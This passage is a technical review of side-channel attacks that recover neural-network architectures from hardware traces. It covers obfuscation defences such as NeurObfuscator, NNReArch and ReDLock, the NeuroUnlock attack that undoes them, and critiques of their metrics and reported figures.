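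Leaving out the activation between the original layer and the identity layer would be simpler. Wei and colleagues' method for arbitrary activations starts this way. It makes the new activation a mixture of the ordinary function and a straight line, sets it to the straight line at first, and lets training make it nonlinear later. A defender could keep the straight line, but the trace would then contain two convolutions with no activation between them, which might look suspicious to an attacker who can detect activations.

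Marson, Hamburg and Handschuh (2022), in *Protection Of Neural Networks By Obfuscation Of Neural Network Architecture*, a patent application from the company Cryptography Research, use an identity that lets any number pass through ReLU:

z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

For z = −3, this gives 0 − 3 = −3. A dummy layer built on it would need twice as many channels, but would also work on inputs that can be negative.

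Batch normalisation causes a similar problem, because normalising values a second time generally changes them. During inference it computes

y = γ × (x − E) / √(Var + ε) + β

where E and Var are a stored mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Li and colleagues avoid a second normalisation by inserting the new layer before the existing one. Zhou and colleagues instead give the new layer its own batch normalisation and set it to cancel itself out, with γ = √(Var + ε) and β = E. If the mean is 4 and the square root is 2, an input of 10 becomes 3 after normalisation, and 3 × 2 + 4 restores it to 10.

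Chen and colleagues planned to keep training the enlarged network, so they had to run training data through it to estimate the mean and variance. A defender can choose the mean and variance directly, because they stay fixed during inference.

### Adding a layer of zeros

Skipping places a new convolution beside the existing path instead of in it. All its weights are zero, and the network adds its output to the original map:

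X + U ∗ X = X, with U = 0

The trace contains an extra convolution. An attacker who follows memory addresses may also infer a branch like those in a real ResNet.

An activation in the new layer only has to return zero for an input of zero. ReLU, swish and GELU do this, but sigmoid does not. Skipping therefore needs no fake activation to disguise a network that uses swish or GELU. Painter draws the same contrast between his own method for deepening networks, which adds a block with zero output, and the identity layers in *Net2Net*, which need an idempotent activation. Any batch normalisation in the new layer must also output zero, which the defender can ensure by setting γ and β to zero.

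Zhou and colleagues make other additions of this kind. For example, they add connections between existing layers and multiply the values these connections carry by zero. They also replace layers that have no weights with equivalent convolutions. Average pooling over 2 × 2 squares, for example, becomes a 2 × 2 convolution with a weight of ¼ at each position. In an ordinary convolution, the weights between different channels must be zero, or the layer would also add those channels together. They chose their transformations partly to make the disguised design harder for a thief to train.

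Marson and colleagues describe a wider range of dummy parts. One type of node outputs the same constant whatever its input, and an adjusted bias in the next node cancels it. Other nodes produce pairs of outputs that add up to a constant, such as sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(−z), which sum to 1. Marson and colleagues also propose changing the dummy operations from time to time, so that an attacker cannot gather consistent measurements over many runs. The application includes no measurements of protection or speed. Cryptography Research filed a provisional version in December 2020, so the company was working on similar ideas at about the same time as Li and colleagues.

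### The same algebra in transformers

The 2021 transformations were designed for image classifiers, but most have counterparts for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) gives proofs for six of them. One widens the block of two fully connected layers inside each transformer layer by adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. This works with GELU as well as ReLU. Another inserts a complete transformer layer. Each transformer layer adds its results to its input, so a new layer whose final weights are all zero passes its input through unchanged.

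Adding channels to a model that uses RMSNorm requires an extra correction. This form of normalisation, common in language models, divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared values. Extra channels change that mean even if they contain only zeros. The vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, but (3, 4, 0, 0) has a mean square of 6.25, so the normalised 3 rises from 0.85 to 1.2. Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the layer's scaling weights by √(old width / new width), which is 0.71 here.

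Copying also works if it leaves attention unchanged. Attention consists of several heads, each of which computes scores for how much every position in the text should draw on the others. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) copies whole heads and divides only the output weights by the number of copies. Scaling the weights that determine the scores would change the scores. These methods were made for training rather than secrecy, and *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) traces them back to *Net2Net* and *Network Morphism*.

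### What each change costs

Li and colleagues measured how much four of these changes slowed single convolutions of various sizes. The table compares these slowdowns with the extra multiplications each change should need for a 3 × 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels, assuming the skipping layer also has 3 × 3 filters.

| Change to one convolution | Operations added | Extra multiplications (calculated) | Extra latency (measured) |
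|---|---|---|---|
| Branching in two, by output channels | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 0% | 21–27% |
| Branching in four, by output channels | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 0% | 38–49% |
| Deepening, with 1 × 1 filters | 1 convolution | 11% | 39–89% |
| Skipping | 1 convolution | 100% | 70–130% |

Splitting adds less time because it divides work that the GPU already had to do. A k × k convolution with c input channels and j output channels needs k² × c × j multiplications for each output position. Two halves need k² × c × j/2 each, for the same total. The extra time comes from launching more kernels, rereading the input for each branch and joining the results. Smaller kernels may also leave part of the GPU idle.

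A skipping layer with the same filter size adds k² × j × j multiplications, which is as many as the original layer has when c = j. The GPU performs all of them even though every weight is zero, which fits the measured increase of around 100%.

An identity layer with 1 × 1 filters needs only j × j multiplications per position, a ninth of the original, yet it took far more than a ninth of the time. The likely reason is that moving data to and from memory takes longer than the multiplications, since the layer reads and writes the whole map but does little arithmetic with each value.

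The difference is even larger when measured as extra latency per false layer in the sequence the attacker recovers. Li and colleagues' predictor labels convolutions but not concatenations, so splitting a layer into four branches adds three false layers, at about 13% to 16% extra latency each. Deepening or skipping adds between 39% and 130% per false layer.

Even branching would slow the convolutions by more than a fifth if the defender split every one in two. Splitting one layer that accounts for 4% of a network's running time adds only about 1% to the total. Li and colleagues therefore had to choose which layers to change, and they used an automated search to find combinations that fitted a small latency budget.

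## 2021 to 2022: compiler changes and the search for a cheap disguise

Rewriting a network's layers changes the graph that goes into the compiler. Li and colleagues also changed how the compiler groups the graph's operations into kernels and how it divides the work inside each kernel. Both changes alter the trace without adding layers.

### How a compiler produces kernels

NeurObfuscator builds on TVM, an open-source compiler that works in two main stages. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) describes the first stage as a series of changes to the whole graph. For example, the compiler plans where to keep intermediate results in memory, arranges data to suit the hardware, and fuses operations.

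Fusion reduces memory traffic. Without it, a convolution writes its output to memory, and a separate ReLU kernel reads that output and writes the result. A fused kernel applies ReLU before writing the output to memory. On an NVIDIA Titan X GPU, fusion made the tested operations up to twice as fast.

TVM's rules allow only some operations to merge. Simple operations such as addition, which turn each value into one new value, can merge with each other. A sum over many values can merge with simple operations that come before it, and a convolution can merge with those that come after it. Sorting cannot merge with anything. A typical kernel therefore contains one convolution and the simple operations that follow it.

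In the second stage, TVM writes code for each fused operation. A formula defines each output value, and a schedule determines how the GPU calculates it. For example, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications under any schedule. If the schedule cuts the matrices into 8 × 8 tiles, the GPU loads 128 values for each pair of tiles and uses them in 512 multiplications. With 16 × 16 tiles, it loads 512 values for each pair and uses them in 4,096 multiplications, so it loads half as many values per multiplication. Changing the tile size leaves the arithmetic the same but changes the memory traffic, which an attacker uses to estimate a layer's size.

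There are too many schedules to try them all. TVM's original tuner, AutoTVM, trains a model to predict which schedules will be fast, and *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (2018) describes how that model can apply what it learns from one operation to another. Compilers still work in much the same way. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) describes the task as a search over combinations of choices such as tile size, loop order, memory placement and how work is divided among threads.

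### Why compiling alone gives no protection

Some researchers had proposed TVM as a defence because its kernels differ from those in NVIDIA's library. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* also lists compiler optimisations among the factors that make traces noisy and unpredictable.

Li and colleagues tested whether automatic tuning would supply that unpredictability. They tuned one convolution three times, with limits of 200, 400 and 800 trials. Each run produced the same schedule, with very similar cycle counts, memory reads and cache use. The tuner searches for the fastest schedule and is not designed to vary its output. An attacker with the same compiler and GPU model can therefore reproduce the victim's kernels.

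One convolution is a small test, but the attack results from the same work support the same conclusion. Predictors recovered the layer sequences of undisguised, TVM-compiled networks almost perfectly from cache counters. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later also recovered compiled networks on ordinary processors with high accuracy by monitoring the processor's cache.

### Limiting fusion

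The first of the two compiler changes is selective fusion. TVM normally merges as many simple operations into a convolution as its rules allow. Li and colleagues set a limit, N, on how many it may merge. With N = 0, a convolution followed by batch normalisation and ReLU becomes three kernels instead of one.

This gives the attacker two extra kernels to account for. It also changes the convolution's own kernel, which takes less time and moves a different amount of data. Overall, single convolutions became 14% to 15% slower, compared with 21% to 27% when one is split into two branches.

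The extra kernels are real operations from the original network, so an attacker who identified them correctly would not be misled. But Li and colleagues' predictors had no label for normalisation or ReLU, which never appeared as separate kernels in their training data. They can therefore mistake a separate ReLU kernel for a convolution or a pooling layer. An attacker who also trained on unfused networks could probably learn to recognise these kernels and ignore them.

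### Changing the schedule

The tuner kept returning the same schedule, so Li and colleagues edited that schedule by hand. Each change to the set of schedules the tuner searched would have required another slow round of tuning.

In their example, the tuner had divided the two sides of the work into tiles of 4 × 8 × 4 and 2 × 4 × 2. Li and colleagues set one of the three numbers in each tile to 1 and chose the other two to be as close together as possible while keeping the same product. This changed 4 × 8 × 4 to 1 × 8 × 16 (product 128) and 2 × 4 × 2 to 1 × 4 × 4 (product 16). The kernel still does the same work, but in differently shaped pieces.

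Setting each of the three numbers to 1 in turn gave three new schedules, all with noticeably different latency and cache use from the original. The first slowed the kernel only slightly, while the second greatly increased its running time and memory reads. The defender therefore has to measure each new schedule before using it.

Li and colleagues then tried 100 random schedules on the VGG-19 convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels. Some produced a DER above 1 while adding about 1% to the latency. Widening the previous layer had added about four times as much latency for a similar DER. Schedule changes were the most effective of the four methods for hiding layer sizes.

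Li and colleagues changed the tile sizes, and they measured a change in the amount of data read from memory too. *NeuroPlug* (2024), which proposes a defence for specialised neural-network processors, nevertheless objects that they only shuffle the order in which the hardware accesses tiles, and so leave the number of accesses unchanged. That would be a serious weakness in a defence based on reordering.

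A schedule still cannot hide everything. The kernel has to read every input and weight at least once, and the number of multiplications stays the same for a given method of convolution. Li and colleagues' attacker also only trained the random forest that estimated the sizes on ordinary schedules. An attacker who trained it on many schedules for each layer would probably get much better estimates, though they would still be less precise than for an undisguised network.

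### Searching for a cheap combination

NeurObfuscator offers eight kinds of change, and the defender has to decide which to apply to each layer. Li and colleagues divided them into four that disguise the layer sequence (branching, deepening, skipping and selective fusion) and four that disguise the layer sizes (widening layers, widening filters, dummy additions and schedule changes). The tool searches each group separately.

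Even one group allows a huge number of combinations. Branching offers five options per layer: no split, or a split into two or four parts by either input or output channels. Deepening and skipping can each be on or off, which makes 20 options per layer before counting fusion. A network with 18 such layers would have 20¹⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²³. Li and colleagues kept the number from growing further by not letting the tool disguise layers it had added.

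The tool uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Each candidate has one list for each kind of change, and each entry in a list gives the option for one layer. To score a candidate, the tool compiles the disguised network, runs it on the defender's GPU, and measures its latency and trace. Simulated attackers then try to recover the original layers from the trace.

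These attackers are the LSTM predictors that Li and colleagues had trained on random networks. The tool averages the LER over several of them, so a candidate is less likely to score well because of one predictor's quirks. It used all 15 predictors for the small CIFAR-10 networks, but only the three largest with access to cache counters for the ImageNet networks.

The score, or fitness, combines this average with the latency:

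fitness = average LER / (ε + ((T − (1 + B) × T\*) / T\*)²)

T is the latency of the disguised network, T\* is the original latency, and B is the latency budget, so B = 0.02 allows 2% more time. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose that ε is 0.0001 and the budget is 2%. A candidate with an LER of 2 that adds exactly 2% to the running time scores 2 / 0.0001 = 20,000. If it adds 3%, the squared difference from the budget is 0.0001, which doubles the denominator and halves the score to 10,000. A candidate with the same LER that adds only 1% also scores 10,000. Because the score is highest at the budget, the formula can favour a slower network over an equally well disguised faster one, and it does not strictly rule out going over the budget.

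In each generation, the fitter half of the population produces new candidates. The algorithm takes two parents, cuts their lists at a random point and joins the pieces. It then adds random noise to the entries, rounds them to valid options, and discards the less fit half of all candidates. The noise starts out large so the early generations cover a wide range, and it halves every four generations.

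The population was 16, and the scores settled after about 20 generations, so the tool tests at most a few hundred candidates for each network, but it has to compile and run every one. The defender also has to train the simulated attackers once for each model of GPU.

### What a 2% budget achieved

The best-known result for the layer sequence is an average LER of 2.44 for ResNet-18 on an RTX 3090, with a 2% latency budget. The original sequence had 18 labelled layers, so this corresponds to 44 insertions, deletions and substitutions. Li and colleagues averaged each result over three runs of the search.

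They also tested VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 on the same GPU, and VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 on a GTX 1660. When they allowed only one kind of change at a time, branching and selective fusion gave the highest LER for a 2% budget. Combining all four kinds worked better than any one alone.

The LER was much higher for the two small VGG networks than for ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, partly because the same number of errors gives a higher LER in a shorter network. For example, twenty errors give an LER of 2 in a 10-layer network and 0.63 in a 32-layer one.

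Most of the 44 errors on ResNet-18 probably came from the predictors misidentifying kernels, because the 2% time budget was too small to add that many layers. If all 18 layers took equal time, 2% of the total would be 36% of one layer's time. Splitting a convolution into four adds about 13% to 16% of its original time for each extra convolution, so the budget would allow two or three extra convolutions, or a few more if the quickest layers were split. But the edit distance between two sequences cannot exceed the length of the longer one, so a distance of 44 means the predictors returned at least 44 layers, 26 too many.

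Different predictors misread disguised networks in different ways. The search scored hundreds of candidates with the same predictors that produced the final LER, so it had many chances to exploit their particular weaknesses. Li and colleagues did not check the result with a predictor kept out of the search. Such a predictor would probably have made fewer errors, even without training on disguised networks.

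For layer sizes, Li and colleagues ran the full search on a single layer, the VGG-19 convolution they had used to test schedules. The budget here is a share of that layer's latency.

| Latency budget | Recovered input channels (true: 64) | Recovered output channels (true: 128) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 128 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 177 | 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 | 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225 | 92 | 2.80 |
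| 10% | 176 | 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 | 413 | 3.43 |

The first 1% of added latency produced most of the effect. Doubling the budget from 10% to 20% raised the DER by only 0.19. The LER also rose more slowly than the budget in the sequence tests. Li and colleagues explain that the search first uses the changes that are most effective and add the least latency, so a larger budget can only add worse ones.

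A high DER does not guarantee that the attacker will believe the estimated dimensions. The convolutions in VGG-19 have 64, 128, 256 or 512 output channels, and a designer would be unlikely to choose 207 or 93. The attacker also estimates the first convolution's 64 output channels a second time, as the input channels of the second convolution. Li and colleagues' attacker averages the two estimates when they differ, but a more careful attacker could treat a large difference as a sign that the defender had altered one of the layers.

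Li and colleagues did not test their tool against an attacker who retrains on disguised networks. This is the most important omission because they published the tool's source code, so an attacker can disguise random networks with it and train on the resulting traces as in the standard attack, using the original layers as labels.

They also did not measure throughput when the GPU processes inputs in batches, as many servers do. Larger batches could reduce the relative overhead of branching, since launching a kernel takes about the same time whatever the batch size. But the number of extra multiplications from a deepening or skipping layer grows with the batch. TVM also optimises for fixed input sizes, so a defender who changed the batch size would probably have to repeat the search.

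They also did not test what a thief could do with the wrong architecture. They left for future work the tests of training a new model with it and using it to create adversarial inputs. Errors in layer sizes alone might not prevent a thief from creating those inputs, since they made no difference to Hu and colleagues' adversarial attack.

### Making different layers look alike

*NNReArch* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) also uses schedules as a disguise, but tries to make one layer look like another specific layer. The attacker holds a probe near the chip and records its electromagnetic emissions. The chip is an FPGA, which has reconfigurable circuits, running an open-source accelerator called VTA that takes its programs from TVM. The attacker knows the accelerator's configuration, but not the network's layers or schedules.

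They first worked out how a convolution appears in the trace. The accelerator computes in a burst, pauses while it waits for data, and repeats. Each burst contains several spikes of about the same width. The total length is

trace = M × (N × w + S)

where M is the number of repeats, N is the number of spikes in each burst, w is the width of a spike, and S is the length of the pause.

The schedule affects these numbers because it divides the layer into blocks. Let a be the number of blocks for the input channels, b the number for the output channels, h and g the numbers for the height and width of the map, and v the number of threads. If the layer's output map is the same size as its input map, then

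N = input channels / (16 × a)

M = (input channels × a × h × g) / (16 × b × v)

The accelerator handles 16 channels at once, so a layer with 256 input channels and no division into blocks has 16 spikes in each burst. Dividing those channels into two blocks leaves 8 spikes per burst, and Luo and colleagues saw the burst become almost half as long.

To disguise a layer, they look for a different one that needs the same number of matrix operations and can have the same number of repeats. In their example, the real layer has twice as many channels as the layer it imitates, but a feature map with half the height and width. The table includes the M and N values from their formulas.

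| | Real layer | Imitated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output channels | 256 and 256 | 128 and 128 |
| Map size | 14 × 14 | 28 × 28 |
| Filter size | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 |
| Schedule (a, b, h, g, v) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 2, 2, 2 |
| Matrix operations | 451,584 | 451,584 |
| Repeats, M | 4 | 4 |
| Spikes per burst, N | 16 | 8 |

The bursts of the two layers take about the same time, but the real layer has shorter pauses between them. Luo and colleagues therefore add an instruction that makes the accelerator wait for about 0.35 milliseconds in each pause. This instruction can only lengthen a pause, so the imitated layer must be the slower of the two.

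Luo and colleagues conclude that the two traces are then indistinguishable, but their formula for N gives the real layer twice as many spikes in each burst. An attacker who can count the spikes could still tell the layers apart. Dividing the real layer's input channels into two blocks and its output channels into four, a schedule Luo and colleagues did not test, would give M = 4 and N = 8, the same values as the imitated layer.

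NNReArch's main claim, that it doubles the attacker's effort while adding 3.06% to running time, is based on a different mode that uses neither imitation nor added pauses. Effort here means the number of plausible combinations of layer size and schedule, which the attacker tries one layer at a time until the predicted trace matches the real one.

For the second convolution in VGG-19, two filter sizes, two strides, 36 ways to divide the map, three ways to divide the input channels and two thread settings give 864 combinations. There are also 15 ways to divide the output channels, counted across five plausible channel numbers, which brings the total to 864 × 15 = 12,960.

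AutoTVM makes this easier because it gives identical layers the same schedule. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers but only nine kinds. Once the attacker has solved one layer, each exact repeat takes a single guess. NNReArch gives the repeats different schedules that are almost as fast. This increases the total number of combinations 2.71 times, from 62,559 to 169,712. The running time of the convolutions rises from 1,670 to 1,721 milliseconds.

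An attacker who knows about this defence can undo much of its effect by assuming that a layer has the same size as the last one and trying only different schedules. Luo and colleagues list 216 to 395 schedules that compile for each kind of layer that repeats, so the seven repeated layers would take about 2,200 guesses instead of 75,200. The total would fall from 169,712 to about 97,000, which is 1.5 times the figure for AutoTVM. Even 169,712 comparisons would be little work for a computer that already had the predicted traces. Luo and colleagues did not carry out an attack, so they did not measure how long one would take or how often it would succeed.

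The stronger mode uses imitation and pauses on 8 of VGG-19's 16 convolutions, which raises the running time by 15.4%. Luo and colleagues argue that each wrong guess about a layer would also mislead the attacker about the next one, but they give no figure for the attacker's extra effort.

In both modes, the disguise stays the same from run to run, so an attacker can average many recordings to remove noise, as Luo and colleagues did with 50 recordings for each trace. Some later defences use hardware to vary each run. *PermuteV* (2025) describes one called ShuffleV, which randomly reorders a processor's instructions and inserts dummy ones without recompiling the program.

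Using NeurObfuscator or NNReArch today would require an old version of TVM or new code. In March 2026, a TVM developer, tlopex (2026), listed AutoTVM and VTA as removed. *Phasing out Legacy Components*, a post on the project's forum, recommends a newer tuner, MetaSchedule, and says older components will remain available in past releases. Current compilers still set tile sizes and which operations are fused, so a defender could make similar changes in them.

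### Disguising files and programs

Other obfuscation tools protect against someone who has a copy of the network's file or compiled program. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) disguises the model files in phone apps by renaming layers, moving the weights into a software library and adding fake layers. The library ignores the fake layers when the network runs, so running time rises by only about 1%, but a side-channel trace would probably change very little. *Proteus* (Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, 2024) hides a network from an outside company hired to make it faster. It cuts the network's graph into pieces and mixes them with realistic fakes, then puts the original network back together before running it. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) protects compiled programs from tools that reconstruct the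 layers from the code. It fuses more operations than TVM normally allows, which is the opposite of selective fusion, and adds fake operations that normal inputs rarely trigger. The better of two reconstruction tools then recovered only 3% of the compiled functions in image networks and 47% in language and protein models, while running time rose by 7.8% to 36.1%. The extra fusion would probably change a side-channel trace as well, but the defence was tested only against tools that analyse the program itself. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) continues this line of work.

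## 2022: an attack that learns to reverse the disguise

In July 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues presented NeuroUnlock, an attack built on NeurObfuscator's public source code. They disguised random networks with the tool and trained a translation model to turn each disguised layer sequence back into the original.

### Translating layer sequences

NeuroUnlock begins with the standard attack. The attacker generates 5,000 random networks for images in the CIFAR-10 format, records their traces and trains five LSTM predictors on the traces. These predictors would be enough against an unprotected victim, but they return a sequence with false layers when the victim is disguised.

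The attacker then generates another 2,000 random networks and disguises them with the tool, using the same five predictors as the simulated attackers in its search. This produces pairs of sequences, one disguised and one original. Ahmadi and colleagues used four-fifths of these networks to train the translation model and kept the rest for testing.

The model comes from OpenNMT, an open-source toolkit for translating human languages. It treats a network as a sentence and each layer as a word. For example, the word "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" stands for a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels, a 3 × 3 filter, a stride of 1 and padding of 1.

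A two-layer LSTM encoder reads the disguised sequence and stores a vector for each item. A decoder of the same kind then writes out the original sequence one item at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism compares the decoder's state with all the stored vectors and passes on an average weighted toward the most relevant items. Attention suits this task because several disguised layers can correspond to one original layer. For example, the decoder may need information from four fragments to write one convolution.

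The attacker could instead retrain the LSTM predictors directly on disguised traces. The two-stage approach lets the attacker improve the translator without recording new traces, but the translator does not receive the timings or cache counters, which might help distinguish false layers from real ones. Ahmadi and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in this test has system privileges on the victim's machine. NVIDIA's profiler, running on an RTX 2080 Ti, recorded traces of each kernel's cycles, memory traffic and cache performance. An attacker with those privileges could probably copy the compiled program or the weights from memory, unless they were encrypted, and would have little need for a side channel. The experiment is therefore more useful as a test of the disguise than as evidence of what another cloud customer could do.

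The attacker also has the obfuscation tool, a public training dataset, and access to the victim's inputs and outputs. Assuming the attacker has the tool is reasonable, since a defence that works only while its method stays secret would be fragile.

The assumption about layer sizes is much more generous to the attacker. Ahmadi and colleagues treat every size as perfectly recovered because DeepSniffer's estimates are about 98% accurate. But Hu and colleagues measured that accuracy on undisguised networks, and four of NeurObfuscator's eight changes are meant to falsify sizes. Ahmadi and colleagues tested NeuroUnlock only against the changes that disguise the layer sequence.

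Accurate layer sizes probably helped the translator a good deal, since every word of its input includes them. Four neighbouring convolutions with 32 output channels each look like pieces of one 128-channel layer. If the attacker had measured those counts as 51, 18, 40 and 77, it would be harder to see that the four belong together.

It is also unclear how many misread kernels the translator had to handle. According to the description of the method, it learned from sequences the predictors had extracted from traces, but according to the description of the experiments, the sequences came from the networks' Python files, which would be equivalent to reading every disguised network perfectly.

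### How much of the disguise it removed

Ahmadi and colleagues tested 200 random networks for each defence, along with VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. The table includes ReDLock, a randomised defence they proposed in response to their own attack.

| Networks | Defence | LER before NeuroUnlock | LER after NeuroUnlock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | NeurObfuscator | 0.62 | 0.20 | 68% |
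| VGG and ResNet | NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 52% |
| Random | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.60 | 19% |
| VGG and ResNet | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | 14% |

In a ten-layer network, an LER of 0.20 means two mistakes and 0.31 means about three. The random networks were easier for the attack, probably because they came from the same generator as the training data.

Some of the remaining error would occur even without the disguise. In the follow-up paper *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) ran the standard attack on the same four VGG and ResNet models without protection and got an average LER of 0.05. Relative to that baseline, NeurObfuscator added 0.59 to the LER, and NeuroUnlock removed 0.33 of that increase, or 56%.

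Running times provide a check independent of LER. The disguised VGG and ResNet models took 1.37 times as long as the originals on average, while the versions NeuroUnlock recovered took 1.06 times as long, so the translator had evidently removed most of the extra work. Ahmadi and colleagues also trained the recovered version of VGG-11, and its accuracy came within 1.4% of the original's.

But the disguises were weak even before the attack. Their LERs of 0.62 and 0.64 are below the roughly 1 that Ahmadi and colleagues consider safe. Li and colleagues had reported 2.44 for ResNet-18, where most of the errors probably came from predictors misidentifying altered kernels. If the sequences in the NeuroUnlock test came from Python files, its LER would count only the layers that the tool had actually added. The test would then show that an attacker can remove those layers, but not that the attacker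 can correct for misidentified kernels.

### Why a high LER need not mean security

LER comes from speech recognition, where researchers use it to compare a transcript with what someone said. Hu and colleagues adopted it to score an attack, and it works well for that. It is less suited to scoring a defence, because it counts the corrections needed but doesn't measure how easy they are to find.

In a hypothetical example, a network has four convolutions, a fully connected layer and a softmax. A defender splits each convolution into four by output channels, and the attacker reads the split network without error.

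| Original convolution (input → output channels) | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|
| 3 → 64 | four convolutions, each 3 → 16 |
| 64 → 128 | four convolutions, each 64 → 32 |
| 128 → 256 | four convolutions, each 128 → 64 |
| 256 → 512 | four convolutions, each 256 → 128 |

The recovered sequence has 18 layers and the true one has six. Twelve deletions turn one into the other, so

LER = 12 / 6 = 2.0

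That is twice the level that Ahmadi and colleagues consider safe. But the attacker can restore the original by merging neighbouring convolutions that have the same number of input channels and adding up their output channels. For example, four layers of 3 → 16 become one of 3 → 64. Applying this rule throughout the network reduces the LER to zero without any machine learning.

The rule needs refining when consecutive real layers have the same number of inputs. If two 256 → 256 convolutions are each split into four, the attacker sees eight 256 → 64 convolutions. The layer after each group takes 256 inputs, so the attacker ends a group whenever its outputs add up to 256. Memory addresses would also show that the first four layers read one map and the next four read another.

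The LER can also be low when the attacker has no way to correct the error. If a defender adds to this network a single layer that nobody can distinguish from a real one, the LER is only 1/6, or 0.17.

LER has other weaknesses as a target for defenders. A missing ReLU raises the score as much as a missing convolution, although only the convolution has weights. The score also depends on the predictor used on the trace, so a defence can do well by causing errors in that one predictor. *DNN-Alias* argues that a defence tuned to a metric from one attack cannot be relied on against others.

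A recovered architecture can also be wrong and still valuable. In ObfuNAS, Zhou and colleagues chose a victim architecture with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a public collection of trained designs. Disguising it to look as different as possible gave the thief a design with 93.02% accuracy. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) argue in *SparseLock* that defenders will tend to overestimate their security until they measure how much information the side channel still carries.

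### ReDLock's coin flips

Ahmadi and colleagues concluded that NeurObfuscator's search leaves patterns that a translator can learn. Instead of searching, ReDLock makes three separate, random 50:50 choices for each layer: whether to split it, whether to add an identity layer after it, and whether to add a layer of zeros beside it. A layer therefore has a 12.5% chance of staying unchanged.

ReDLock does this 20 times for each network, runs the standard attack on all 20 versions, and keeps the one with the highest LER. The disguise is still fixed when the model is compiled, so every run of the finished network produces the same altered trace.

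These odds give an average of 1.5 changes per layer, and each change adds at least one layer. If the sequence contained only convolutions and fully connected layers, a perfect reading would therefore have an LER of about 1.5, and picking the best of 20 drafts would raise it further. The reported figure is 0.74, possibly because the sequence also included layers such as batch normalisation, which would increase the length that the errors are divided by. Two LERs are comparable only if they count the same kinds of layer.

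According to the paper's abstract, ReDLock is 2.16 times as resilient to NeuroUnlock as NeurObfuscator. The reported averages do not give that number:

- On the VGG and ResNet models, the LER after the attack was 0.64 for ReDLock and 0.31 for NeurObfuscator, a ratio of 2.06.
- On the random networks the figures were 0.60 and 0.20, a ratio of 3.0.
- NeuroUnlock reduced the LER by 0.10 for ReDLock and 0.33 for NeurObfuscator on the VGG and ResNet models, which makes ReDLock 3.3 times as resistant by that measure.

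Rounding does not explain the difference, since values that round to 0.64 and 0.31 give a ratio of at most about 2.11, but averaging a separate ratio for each of the four networks might. The paper also describes the same result as "46% (2.16x) more resilient", although 2.16 times as much is 116% more. The 46% looks like the inverse of the ratio, since 1/2.16 is about 0.46. The 2.16 figure compares error rates, so it does not mean that an attacker needs 2.16 times as much work.

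ReDLock achieves a higher LER but slows networks down more. Networks disguised this way took about twice as long to run as the originals, compared with 1.37 times as long for NeurObfuscator. The added time is therefore about 2.7 times as much (100% instead of 37%), although Ahmadi and colleagues describe ReDLock's slowdown as slightly more than NeurObfuscator's.

### From 2% to 37% extra latency

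NeurObfuscator's overhead in this test is surprising, given that Li and colleagues had run the tool on the same four VGG and ResNet models with a latency budget of 2%, though on a different GPU.

A larger budget most likely explains the gap. Ahmadi and colleagues do not state their budget, but in *DNN-Alias* they ran NeurObfuscator with budgets of 20% and 60%. The tool's scoring formula gives higher scores to candidates that use the whole budget, so a budget of that size would produce a slowdown like the one they measured.

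The experiments may also have left out selective fusion, one of the changes that slow the network least. The paper describes splitting, deepening and skipping but not selective fusion, which happens inside the compiler and would not appear in a layer sequence taken from a Python file. Without it, the search would have to rely more on changes that slow the network more.

Small networks also allow few changes that add little running time. If ten layers take equal time, splitting one in two adds 2.1% to 2.7% to the total, which exceeds a 2% budget. The difference between the GPUs may also matter, because splitting a small layer can leave much of a large GPU idle.

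So nobody has tested NeuroUnlock against the 2% disguises that made NeurObfuscator attractive. Those disguises would contain fewer false layers for a translator to remove, so more of their LER would probably come from misread kernels.

### Using the recovered design to fool the victim

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether the recovered designs helped an attacker create adversarial inputs against a victim model, a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each substitute model on the victim's outputs, altered images until the substitute misclassified them, and counted how many also fooled the victim.

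| Design of the substitute model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original VGG-11 | 98% |
| Disguised by NeurObfuscator | 0.3% |
| Disguised by NeurObfuscator, then recovered by NeuroUnlock | up to 75%, average 51.7% |
| Disguised by ReDLock | 0.3% |
| Disguised by ReDLock, then recovered by NeuroUnlock | 40% on average |
| GoogLeNet, off the shelf | 14% |
| Inception-V3, off the shelf | 48% |
| ResNet-34, off the shelf | 88% |

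In the last row, an attacker who ignored the side channel and downloaded ResNet-34 did better than one who used NeuroUnlock, and nearly as well as one who knew the true architecture. Hiding the architecture therefore gave this victim almost no protection against adversarial inputs, which undermines the case for either defence.

*DNN-Alias* repeats these three results for public designs and argues that the attacker doesn't know which family to choose. But the attacker in both papers can query the victim, so it can try a few altered images from each substitute and keep whichever substitute works. Even choosing among the three at random would succeed 50% of the time on average, about the same as NeuroUnlock's 51.7%.

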